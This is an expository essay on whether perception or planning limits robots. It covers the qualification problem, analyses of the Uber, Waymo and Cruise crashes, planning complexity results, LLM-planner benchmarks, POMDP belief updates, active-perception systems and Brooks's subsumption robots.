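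A false entry can also stop a robot before it moves. Suppose noise in the depth picture makes an 80 mm bowl appear 87 mm wide. The bowl then seems too wide for the 85 mm gripper, so a precondition for picking it up is false in the robot's model, and the planner, given that model, correctly reports that no plan exists. In one set of experiments with a real robot that moved objects on shelves, the most common failures were that the planner found no valid plan, because of inaccurate preconditions, or that the robot reached its step limit. Less often, noisy depth readings gave the objects or shelves the wrong shape, and the robot botched a movement.

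| Error in the world model | What the robot does | What a log is likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| The mug's position is off by 15 mm | Brings a finger down on the rim | Failed grasp |
| A precondition is marked true but is false | Tries an action that can't work | Failed action |
| A precondition is marked false but is true | Stays still | No plan found |
| An obstacle is missing | Moves through the space the obstacle fills | Collision |

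Nothing in the last column points to perception, which is one reason why counts of failures by cause disagree.

### The conditions nobody lists

A planner can also fail when every entry in its world model is true. Even if all three preconditions of pick(mug, table) hold, the action can fail because someone has glued the mug down or its handle has caught on the cereal box. An engineer could add "the mug is not glued down" and "the handle is free" to the definition, but the action could still fail for another reason, such as washing-up liquid making the mug slippery.

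John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, called the difficulty of listing every condition an action depends on the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars, and the oars must be unbroken and fit the rowlocks. However long the list becomes, anyone can think of another condition. A rule that included them all would be useless, because the robot could never confirm every condition before acting.

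McCarthy's answer was to let a reasoner assume that nothing unusual is the matter. The rule for picking up the mug gets one extra condition that stands for all the unlisted ones:

hand_empty ∧ at(robot, table) ∧ on(mug, table) ∧ ¬abnormal → pick(mug, table) succeeds.

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In a method he called circumscription, the reasoner assumes as few abnormalities as the known facts allow. If the robot knows nothing about any glue, it concludes that the pick will succeed. If it learns that someone has glued the mug down, it withdraws the conclusion. Circumscription is similar to the closed-world assumption and has the same weakness, which is that the robot will keep expecting success until it learns about the glue.

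On real robots, the assumptions built into action definitions failed in many ways. One proposed remedy was to include sensing steps in the plan and treat failure as a possible outcome of each action. This makes plans much larger. If each of ten actions may succeed or fail, the planner has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of outcomes to consider instead of one. The proposal therefore included reusing stored plans from earlier cases to keep the search manageable.

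Better sensing helps with the qualification problem only if the world model can represent what the sensors detect. The shape-sorter robot's safety software, for example, kept the arm inside a permitted box by checking a single point between the fingertips. In two trials, the agent misread a standing prism as lying on its side, chose the wrong angle of approach and turned the gripper ninety degrees in mid-air. The point stayed inside the box both times, but the body of the gripper swept towards the arm in one trial, which ended in an emergency stop, and into the table in the other. Misperception led to the dangerous movement, and the software allowed it because the check was based on the assumption that the gripper is safe wherever its tip is safe. Measuring the tip's position perfectly would not have changed the result of the check.

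### Three failures on the road

Self-driving cars are robots, and investigators or the companies have published detailed accounts of the chain of causes behind some of their crashes. Like a kitchen robot, these cars sense their surroundings, keep a world model, apply rules to it and plan. They also have to forecast what other road users will do, which matters less to a robot working alone in a kitchen.

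One can tell whether a failure came from perception or from an assumption by imagining that the facts in the car's world model were corrected but its rules stayed the same. Perception was at fault if the car would then have acted safely, but if it would have done the same thing anyway, the fault was in an assumption or in the planning.

Forecasts are hard to classify as either perception or planning. Perception should supply a pedestrian's current position and speed, but predicting where she will be in two seconds also requires assumptions about how people move. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers object detection, path prediction and emergency braking in one chapter on "motion planning", so counting failures by chapter heading would attribute failures in all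 three to planning.

#### Uber in Tempe, 2018

That report concerns an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in time. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, 0.4 seconds later. The car reported no sensor faults, but the NTSB timeline shows that its software kept reclassifying her.

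| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
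| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Two rules turned these changes in classification into false predictions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate speed from a single position, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. If the classification lasted a little longer, a second rule gave the object a goal typical of its class. For vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane, this was generally to travel along the lane. The software therefore predicted that she would move up the left lane, when she was in fact walking across the road towards the car's own lane.

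The design also did not account for jaywalking. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the main report, explains that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have forecast her crossing from her measured speed, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, which NTSB investigators attribute to her crossing away from a crosswalk.

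Given these forecasts, the car's plans were reasonable until the last moments. It stayed in its lane, and 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer to the right of what it treated as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds the software recognized an emergency. It then suppressed braking for a full second, as designed. Uber had weakened the emergency response in this way because it didn't trust the car's perception and worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

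The bad forecasts probably mattered more than the delay. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have been doing about 35 mph. An earlier response would have avoided the crash without emergency braking. Stopping from 45 mph within 88 metres, for example, takes a deceleration of only about 2.3 m/s².

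NTSB investigators asked Uber what difference its software changes after the crash would have made, and the company replayed the sensor data through the revised version. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. According to Uber, it recognized the pedestrian at 88 metres, classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before that time. Uber ran this test itself. The software also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the position history alone would have helped.

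This failure is better described as one of assumption than of perception, although the case is mixed. There is some case for blaming perception, because the existing rules might have predicted the crossing if the world model had consistently identified the woman as a pedestrian. But the sensors tracked her from the first detection to the crash, and uncertain classifications are normal at night. The software was unsafe because it discarded an object's known positions each time its classification changed and assumed that anything in a lane would follow the lane. The NTSB's official probable cause, though, was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, with Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

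#### Waymo in Phoenix, 2023

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane beside it. A driverless Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

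Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, made because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the official notice to the US road safety regulator, adds that the pickup's rearmost axle was steered at a significant angle, so the pickup persistently failed to follow behind the tow truck. Neither account describes any failure to detect the pickup. The recall covered the software on 444 vehicles.

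Waymo didn't state which rule produced the wrong prediction. The description fits software that predicts a vehicle will travel roughly the way it points, or that a towed vehicle will swing into line behind the one in front. Either prediction is nearly always right. Suppose a truck moves at 10 m/s while pointing 20° away from its direction of travel. A forecast that followed the line of its body would drift sideways from its actual path by 10 × sin 20° = 3.4 metres each second, which is about the width of a lane. After a second or so, the forecast would show a clear lane, and a planner using it would sensibly keep driving.

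If the car already had the pickup's position and angle right, correcting the facts wouldn't have helped, so "assumption" is the better name here. The second collision supports this, because random measurement errors would be unlikely to make two cars hit the same truck within minutes, but a shared false rule easily would. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had run into a similar problem that spring. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes software that could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, which also bend in the middle. Both companies fixed the fault with a software update.

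#### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise's worst crash happened on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a redacted copy of the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

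The failure before the taxi hit the pedestrian was different from the failure afterwards. The taxi's software had been tracking her for more than half a minute. It classified her and the Nissan correctly and forecast both their paths. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent analysis of the company's reports, points out that 4.8 seconds before the taxi's impact, those forecasts were consistent with a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian. But the software checked only whether either path would cross the taxi's own. It had the necessary facts but no rule that used them, so "assumption" describes this part well.

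Whether the taxi could have avoided her is disputed. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane, and concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have stopped in time. Koopman replies that there was physically enough time for an immediate response, and that at least some drivers would already have reacted to the first collision. The taxi's software lost track of her two seconds before impact and recognized her only intermittently after that. It commanded braking a quarter of a second before impact, because it detected something in the road ahead, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

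After the impact, the software had to choose between staying put and pulling over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The perception system got the location wrong. Exponent's engineers explain, in a passage quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), that the taxi's own body blocked most of the lidar's view of the pedestrian. Only her raised leg was visible, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

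For a side impact, the rules required a stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and the taxi set off to find a better one. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise lists the map error as a contributing factor and the misread impact as the reason for the manoeuvre.

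The taxi moved after the collision because its software had the woman's position wrong. Exponent rejects the explanation that it moved because it failed to recognize her as a person, since after a collision the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. With her correct position in the world model, the same rules would have called for an emergency stop, so the dragging is better described as a failure of perception than of planning. Cruise's remedy is consistent with this. The company recalled the part of the software that detects and classifies collisions, which was in use on 950 driverless systems, and developed an update that it said would have kept the taxi where it was.

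Koopman gives more weight to the decision to move at all. The software had recently tracked a pedestrian a few feet away and lost her, and the taxi had then hit something. He argues that after a collision no car should move until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, is unambiguous. This one should have waited for a remote operator, he says. In his view, the designers assumed that the software's best estimate was good enough to act on immediately after a crash, when the sensors were least able to provide a good estimate. Requiring certainty about her position would have kept the taxi still despite the misperception. Koopman also warns readers to assume that the company's reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

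The taxi could have driven as far as 100 feet. It stopped after 20 because one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg at a different speed from the others, and the software mistook the difference for a failed wheel-speed sensor.

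## The case that planning is still hard, above all under uncertainty

Koopman's remedy for the Cruise taxi was a rule against moving until it had located everyone, which would not have required better sensors. Roboticists who think the field underrates planning argue from cases like this one that a planner can make up for a good deal of poor perception if it accounts for its own uncertainty. They add that planning is hard even when the robot has exact information about the state, and computer scientists proved a version of that claim decades ago.

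### What the complexity results mean

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. The class PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE. Every known method for such problems takes exponentially long in the worst case. Most computer scientists think this is unavoidable, though nobody has proved it.

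Reif (1979), in *Complexity of the Mover's Problem and Generalizations*, studied how to move a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, past polyhedral obstacles. According to *Lower bounds for motion planning*, a page on the roboticist Steven LaValle's website, Reif proved that motion planning is PSPACE-hard even for a robot made of finitely many polyhedra connected by ball joints. The proof describes a robot with many dangling parts that must move through a complicated system of tunnels. The tunnels force its movements to reproduce the steps of a computation, so a planner that finds a way through has also carried out the computation. John Canny later showed that motion planning lies in PSPACE, which makes it PSPACE-complete.

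*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that task planning with a list of true and false facts is also PSPACE-complete. This kind of planning is hard partly because even the shortest plan can be enormous. For example, a robot might face a row of switches where it can turn a switch on only if every switch to its right is already on, and doing so turns all of those off. The switches then count in binary, so getting n switches from all off to all on takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 switches.

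*Task and Motion Planning Is PSPACE-Complete* shows that combining the two kinds of planning keeps the problem in the same complexity class as either kind alone, under certain technical conditions on the geometry and the actions. Without those conditions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

Uncertainty makes planning harder. When a planning problem lists every possible state individually, it can be solved quickly if the robot can always tell which state it is in. If the robot can't, the problem is PSPACE-complete even with a limit on the number of steps, as Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that without a limit the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability.

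All these theorems are about the worst case, and a kitchen rarely resembles Reif's tunnels or the row of switches. Reif's robot has more joints in larger problems, whereas a kitchen arm has seven. For a fixed number of joints, there are methods whose running time grows only as a power of the number of obstacles, so very fast motion planners don't contradict Reif's theorem. A robot can put ten mugs away in 3,628,800 orders, but almost any order works, so a planner hardly has to search. Most household actions are also easy to undo.

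Some chores are closer to the hard cases. In a full dishwasher or a crammed fridge, the position of each object limits where the others can go, and the robot may have to take things out and put them back. Cooking has irreversible steps. The theorems rule out a planner that is fast on every problem (assuming P ≠ PSPACE, as is widely believed), but they don't show how often a household robot will meet a hard one.

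### Planning errors with a perfect list of facts

Planning competitions test planning without perception, because the planner receives every relevant fact in symbols. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight areas from a 2023 competition. Scorpion Maidu, a winner of that competition, solved 234 of them, with 30 minutes for each. It solved only 22 of 45 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, where a careless push can make the goal unreachable. But many of the tasks were far larger than anything in a home, with up to 477 blocks to stack and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

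Many robots now use a language model as the planner. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang et al., 2025) describes a competition in which 58 teams tried to improve such models. The organizers described each scene in text, listing its objects, their conditions and their relations. In one part of the contest, the models had to produce a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without any special preparation, succeeded on 67.6% of these tasks in the VirtualHome simulator and 72.0% in the BEHAVIOR simulator.

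Bao and colleagues attribute many failures to the way people write. Someone who writes "put the milk in the fridge" doesn't mention walking there, freeing a hand or opening the door, and models trained on human text leave out the same steps. The winning team reached 98.0% in BEHAVIOR using a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, trained on plans that the contest's checking program had helped to correct. The runners-up put rules such as "If CLOSED: OPEN before interacting" into the prompt. Most of the BEHAVIOR errors therefore seem to have come from not knowing the simulator's rules, which a small model could learn. In VirtualHome, the winning team reached 82.6%, still failing on about one task in six.

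*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a harder test of 100 recipes that take 26.6 actions on average. Each model received a full description of a simulated kitchen, including where every object was and what every action required. The model then wrote a complete plan, which a program carried out line by line. None of the six models produced error-free plans for more than 17% of the recipes. If errors were independent, a 17% success rate would correspond to getting each action right about 94% of the time.

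Lu and colleagues separate immediate failures, which stop an action, from latent failures, which let the plan continue but spoil the result. A typical immediate failure is trying to pick up an egg while holding a bowl, when the action requires an empty hand. In a typical latent failure, the robot slices raw chicken and later cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Depending on the model, between 29% and 56% of plans contained a latent failure.

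The researchers also tried a "foresight" prompt, which told the model to work out the consequences of each action before committing to it.

| Model | Error-free plans, basic prompt | Error-free plans, foresight prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% |

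The two largest gains have more than one possible cause. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the basic prompt and high effort with the foresight prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only with the foresight prompt. The foresight prompt also named hygiene hazards that the basic prompt left out, so models given the basic prompt were penalized for breaking rules it didn't state.

In one experiment, Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 act step by step, using a method called ReAct, and gave it an accurate report of the state after every action, much like the information a robot with excellent perception would have. It made almost no immediate errors (0.06 per plan, down from 1.75), but its latent errors rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan, and only 10% of its plans were free of errors. The reports did not reveal latent failures. An ordinary camera would not show bacteria on a cutting board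 either, so a robot has to infer the contamination from its earlier actions.

Newer or larger models plan much better when the rules are explicit. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, more than any of the classical planners. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini still solved 231 after the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string. These models need far more computing power than a classical planner, which can solve some of the tasks in seconds on one processor core. The contrast with SIMMER probably reflects SIMMER's unstated hygiene rules as well as the choice of models and their settings.

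In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a correct plan for 81% of service-robot commands from a single prompt, and for 88% when the researchers split the work into stages. Failed single-prompt plans tended to stop early, break rules about the order of actions or leave out required details. In *MindTopo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of easy planning puzzles about topology but only 18% of hard ones. Some of those failures may come from misreading the puzzles rather than from poor planning.

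*Harness VLA* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much a better planner helps a robot, because it kept the same VLA for the movements and changed only the language model that directed it. Success on the LIBERO-Pro benchmark was 72.1% with GPT-5.5, 82.4% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 92.6% with GPT-6 Astra. On a second benchmark, RoboCasa365, GPT-6 Astra scored only two points higher than GPT-5.5 overall. It did much better on unfamiliar tasks with several steps (42.5% against 13.8%) but worse on familiar ones. A stronger model may also understand the scene better, so better planning may not explain all of the gains.

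Even GPT-6 Astra makes errors like SIMMER's latent failures. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the model concentrates on the current step and can lose track of other changes it has made, such as leaving a refrigerator open. It also has trouble tracking its progress in tasks with many parts.

### Acting on a belief

The planners in these tests received the facts, whereas a robot in a home has to act on evidence that is incomplete and sometimes wrong. The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations, together with three functions:

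- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′.
- Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o if action a has led to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, which is negative for costs such as time.

The robot also starts with a belief state b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After taking action a and observing o, it calculates a new belief b′:

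b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by Z gives more weight to the states that fit the observation, and dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The new belief contains everything from the robot's past observations that is relevant to its decisions. A POMDP is therefore an ordinary planning problem in which beliefs take the place of states, and the goal is to choose actions that earn the most reward on average.

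Suppose a mug is in cupboard A with probability 0.6 and in cupboard B with probability 0.4, and the robot has time to open only one of them. If it opens A, it succeeds 60% of the time. Now suppose it can first use a detector that names the right cupboard 90% of the time, whichever one that is. Looking doesn't move the mug, so the prediction step changes nothing. If the detector reports "A", the probability that the mug is in A becomes

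0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.93.

| Report | How often it occurs | Mug in A | Mug in B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 58% | 93% | 7% | Open A |
| "B" | 42% | 14% | 86% | Open B |

The robot now succeeds 0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.86 = 90% of the time. It already had the detector, so the improvement of 30 percentage points comes from deciding to use it. A perfect detector would add only another 10 points.

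Whether a second look helps depends on the first report. After "A", a second report can't change the decision, because even a contradictory "B" would only return the belief to 60% for A. After "B", a second look raises the chance of success from 86% to 90%. A planner that considers the effort of looking might therefore look again after "B" but not after "A". The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that a robot gathering information needs a well-calibrated rule for when to stop.

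Exact planning under uncertainty soon becomes impossible. Ten objects that could each be in any of five places have 5¹⁰ arrangements, or almost ten million, and the robot's belief must include a probability for each. Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. With five possible actions at each step and two possible observations after each action, the next ten steps could go ten billion ways. Real systems therefore simplify either the belief or the search.

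### Planners that decide where to look

Belief-space planning means planning over both the state of the world and the robot's information about it. A belief-space TAMP system can therefore include actions that gather information, such as opening a drawer to see what is inside. Moving a sensor or an object to get better information is called active perception.

One simplification is to replace probabilities with three values. In *Seeing is Believing*, Zhao, McClinton and colleagues record each fact as true, false or unknown, and use a vision-language model to judge the facts from camera images. Suppose their robot has to throw away the empty cups but can't see into them from the side. The system gives an ordinary planner two versions of the action "look into the cup", one in which the cup is empty and one in which it isn't. The planner picks whichever version leads to the goal more easily.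 If the cup turns out otherwise, the system updates its facts and plans again.

This makes planning fast, but Zhao and colleagues assume that observations are never wrong. In the cupboard example, a report of "A" is right 93% of the time and a report of "B" 86%. Their method would treat either report as certain, so the robot would never take the second look that is useful after "B".

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, April 2026) presents VAP-TAMP, a system that checks the model's first answer. It controls an arm on a wheeled base, with a camera on the wrist. It keeps an explicit world model and passes it to a PDDL planner. It checks every precondition before each action, then checks that the expected effects have occurred.

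To check whether a cup is on the table, VAP-TAMP prompts a vision-language model with five wordings of the same question and takes the majority answer. If the answers conflict, or if the model rates the view as inadequate, the model outputs a direction such as left, above or closer. The robot moves that way and repeats the check, up to a set number of views. When something in the system's world model turns out to be false, perhaps because the cup slipped out of the gripper, the system corrects it and replans.

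Oloo and colleagues ran 100 trials with a real robot, 25 for each of four tasks: carrying a cup to another room, finding a knife and cutting a lemon, storing firewood, and moving a plate from a cluttered table to a shelf. Something unexpected happened in 72 of the trials.

| System | How it deals with surprises | Success |
|---|---|---|
| VAP-TAMP | Checks facts, moves for a better view, replans | 88% |
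| OK-Robot | Uses a vision-language model but doesn't seek new views | 76% |
| COWP | Uses a language model to extend its knowledge of actions, with no motion planning | 69% |

A fourth system, which assumed its state estimate was perfect and could not handle surprises, performed poorly. The table compares whole systems that differ in several ways, so active perception may not account for the entire 12-point lead over OK-Robot. If each system had 100 trials, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1 to 23 points because of chance alone.

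Two narrower tests help explain the result. VAP-TAMP needed fewer views to resolve uncertainty when the vision-language model selected the viewpoints than when the robot went through a fixed set of positions, which took 4.35 views on average. In simulation, the researchers made actions fail at random, including half of all grasps. The robot completed 66.5% of tasks when it checked both preconditions and effects, 53.0% when it checked only effects, and 41.5% when it checked only preconditions. Most of VAP-TAMP's remaining failures in the real trials were manipulation errors. Oloo and colleagues conclude that their method moves the bottleneck from perception to hardware, although they mostly added a better way of deciding when and where to look.

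*Visibility-Aware Task and Motion Planning with Task-Centric Perception* (Chintalapudi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that planning can compensate for imperfect perception, because it compares versions of one system with the same camera and vision networks. The planner first treats its current estimates of the objects' shapes as correct, then works out what the robot would have to see to justify the plan. The space the arm will sweep through must be visibly empty, and there must be a visible surface where each finger will close. If the robot hasn't yet seen one of these places, the planner adds a camera movement before the grasp.

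In the hardest of three tasks, cardboard boxes hid parts of two cleaning supplies from the camera without blocking the arm. A robot that planned only for the goal would never look behind the boxes. The robot succeeded in 2 of 10 trials when it did not plan where to look, and in 10 of 10 when it did.

| Version | Successes over all three tasks |
|---|---|
| TiPToP, a separate system that looks once and then carries out its plan | 5 of 30 |
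| Updates its object models, treating all objects as equally important | 13 of 30 |
| Updates the objects that matter to the plan first | 19 of 30 |
| Also plans where to look | 29 of 30 |

The third version improves on the second because reconstructing each object takes four to five seconds, and the plan shows which objects are worth reconstructing. Chintalapudi and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out these differences, so the gains are probably larger than they would be in an average kitchen.

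Better perception and better planning can each remove the same failures. The planned looks helped only because they gave the robot a more accurate state, so a robot that received the true state from the start wouldn't have needed them. An experiment that supplies the true state would make the whole gain look like a result of better perception, even if a better planner could have achieved most of it with the old camera.

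To choose a good view, a robot needs information about what its next action depends on. Jian and Xu (2026) tested this at a simulated coffee station in *Seeing What Execution Needs*. A robot pressing down ground coffee must see the filter basket, while one placing a cup must see whether the cup lines up with the spout. In one test, a program could pick three of twelve camera images, and a fixed routine then carried out the command. Random choices succeeded 4.7% of the time. A program with rules about what each command requires succeeded 98.9% of the time, but this fell to 19.7% when it ignored the command.

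Seven vision-language models, which could look at all twelve images before choosing three, succeeded between 26.0% and 42.9% of the time. The comparison favours the rule-based selector, because the researchers gave it rules for which parts matter for each command and which parts each view covers. The selector still reached 98.9% when it estimated coverage from the images instead, so the rules about which parts matter for each command seem to matter most. None of the seven models came from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

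The strongest general models sometimes look around without such rules. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes the model moving a real robot's camera to get the view it needed next. In one simulated episode in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a coding agent with only a wrist camera had to put seven cubes and blocks in a bin. It noted that objects might be hidden under the gripper or outside the picture, so it raised the camera to 62 cm above the table before planning. It also decided to look again from close up before each grasp.

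With models this capable, a separate belief state may add little. *Grounded in Imagination* (2026) compares several belief-tracking methods on 240 simulated episodes, all using GPT-6.1 Terra. The best method succeeded in 211 episodes, and a plain agent without belief tracking succeeded in 209. On the 60 tasks that required searching for an object, where belief tracking should be especially useful, the plain agent did slightly better, with 42 successes to 41. Apparently, the model can reason about uncertainty well enough in these environments without a dedicated method.

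### When the belief itself is wrong

Those who blame perception can accept all of this and still object that the robot's belief is reliable only if Z, which describes how often the sensors are wrong and in what way, is accurate. Suppose the robot in the cupboard example thinks its detector is right 90% of the time, but in this kitchen's dim light it is right only 60% of the time. After a report of "B", the robot believes that the mug is in B with probability 86%, when the correct figure is 50%. If it follows the detector, it succeeds 60% of the time, the same as without looking, and planning can't supply the information that the detector doesn't provide.

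Errors that repeat are worse, because extra looks make the robot more confident without making it more accurate. Three reports of "A" from a detector with independent errors would raise the robot's belief in A from 60% to 99.9%. But if a reflection in the cupboard's glass door determines all three reports, the second and third add no information, and the belief should stay at the 93% justified by the first.

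The five questions in VAP-TAMP have the same weakness. If the vision-language model answered each correctly 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But if the model misreads the image itself, all five answers may be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will look like certainty. Oloo and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models provide no calibrated measure of their own uncertainty. An engineer can estimate the error rate from labelled pictures, but it may change with the lighting, the objects or the room.

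The robot can also leave the truth off its list of possibilities. If the mug is in the dishwasher and the belief covers only the two cupboards, the dishwasher has a probability of zero. The update multiplies that zero by other numbers, so no evidence can raise it. Suppose the robot opens both cupboards and finds them empty. If its model rules out inspection mistakes, the observation has a probability of zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. If the model allows for mistakes, the robot will keep searching the same two cupboards.

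Chintalapudi and colleagues avoid this problem in their planner by assuming that the first image contains every object named in the goal. They also assume that the camera can get a view of every region it needs to check, and that further looks generally improve the robot's model of the scene. They suggest adding object search for when something is missing.

A simple precaution is to include "somewhere else" in the belief. If it starts at 10% and two cupboards account for the rest, reliably finding both empty raises it to 100%. The robot then knows that it has to search elsewhere, but not that it should open the dishwasher.

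## The case for acting without an explicit world model

If a robot's designers limit its belief about a mug's location to two cupboards, it can't find the mug in the dishwasher. Some roboticists think the robot shouldn't have been given a list of places at all. In their view, asking whether perception or planning is the bottleneck assumes a boundary between the two that engineers drew for their own convenience. A robot could turn sensor readings into movement without recording where the mug is.

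### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks set out this view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He agreed that turning a scene into symbols is the hard part. In one of his examples, a hungry person is in a room with a chair and some bananas that hang just out of reach. Instead of giving a planning program a photograph of the room, the researcher typed in that there was a person, a chair and some bananas, and that a person can stand on a chair. Those facts make the solution almost obvious, and choosing them from everything else in the room was the step that required intelligence.

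Brooks proposed that robots drop symbols and "use the world as its own model", rather than rely on better programs for producing symbols. Such a robot looks again each time it acts, so it has no stored facts to go out of date.

Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, is a stack of simple control layers, each of which connects sensors to motors. His robot Allen had three layers, and no part of its program held a map of the room or a plan for crossing it. The lowest layer treated each sonar echo as a force pushing Allen away from the object, so the robot moved away from nearby people and walls. The second layer picked a new random heading about every ten seconds. The third looked for distant open space and steered towards it. A higher layer could override signals in the layers below, but the lower layers kept running. If someone stepped in front of Allen on its way across the room,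 the lowest layer moved it aside, and the third layer then corrected its course.

Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. One part of its program drove it up to a can but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm began to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a light beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

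Herbert's hand would also have closed on anything else that broke the beam. A robot that has to fetch a particular mug from a closed cupboard needs some record of an object it can't currently sense. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh made this objection the same year in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* The history of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, from a company Brooks co-founded, supports his objection. The first model, in 2002, cleaned floors without a map. From 2015 the company added a camera and a map to its better models, which let them cover a floor systematically and, later, clean a room the user named.

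### Things that are hard to list

The modern argument for acting without an explicit world model starts with food and cloth, which are hard to describe explicitly. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, has made this argument about tasks such as chopping onions. A whole onion is one object with one position. Once it is chopped into 200 pieces, recording their positions and orientations takes 1,200 numbers, six for each piece, and describing their shapes takes more. Most of the pieces are hidden in the heap, and every cut changes the number of objects. Dough has no separate parts to list, and most of a crumpled shirt's surface is hidden in its folds.

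A cook needs only a sense of where the heap is and whether the pieces are small enough, not those 1,200 numbers. A policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does, can learn from examples which features of the picture matter without anyone having to name them.

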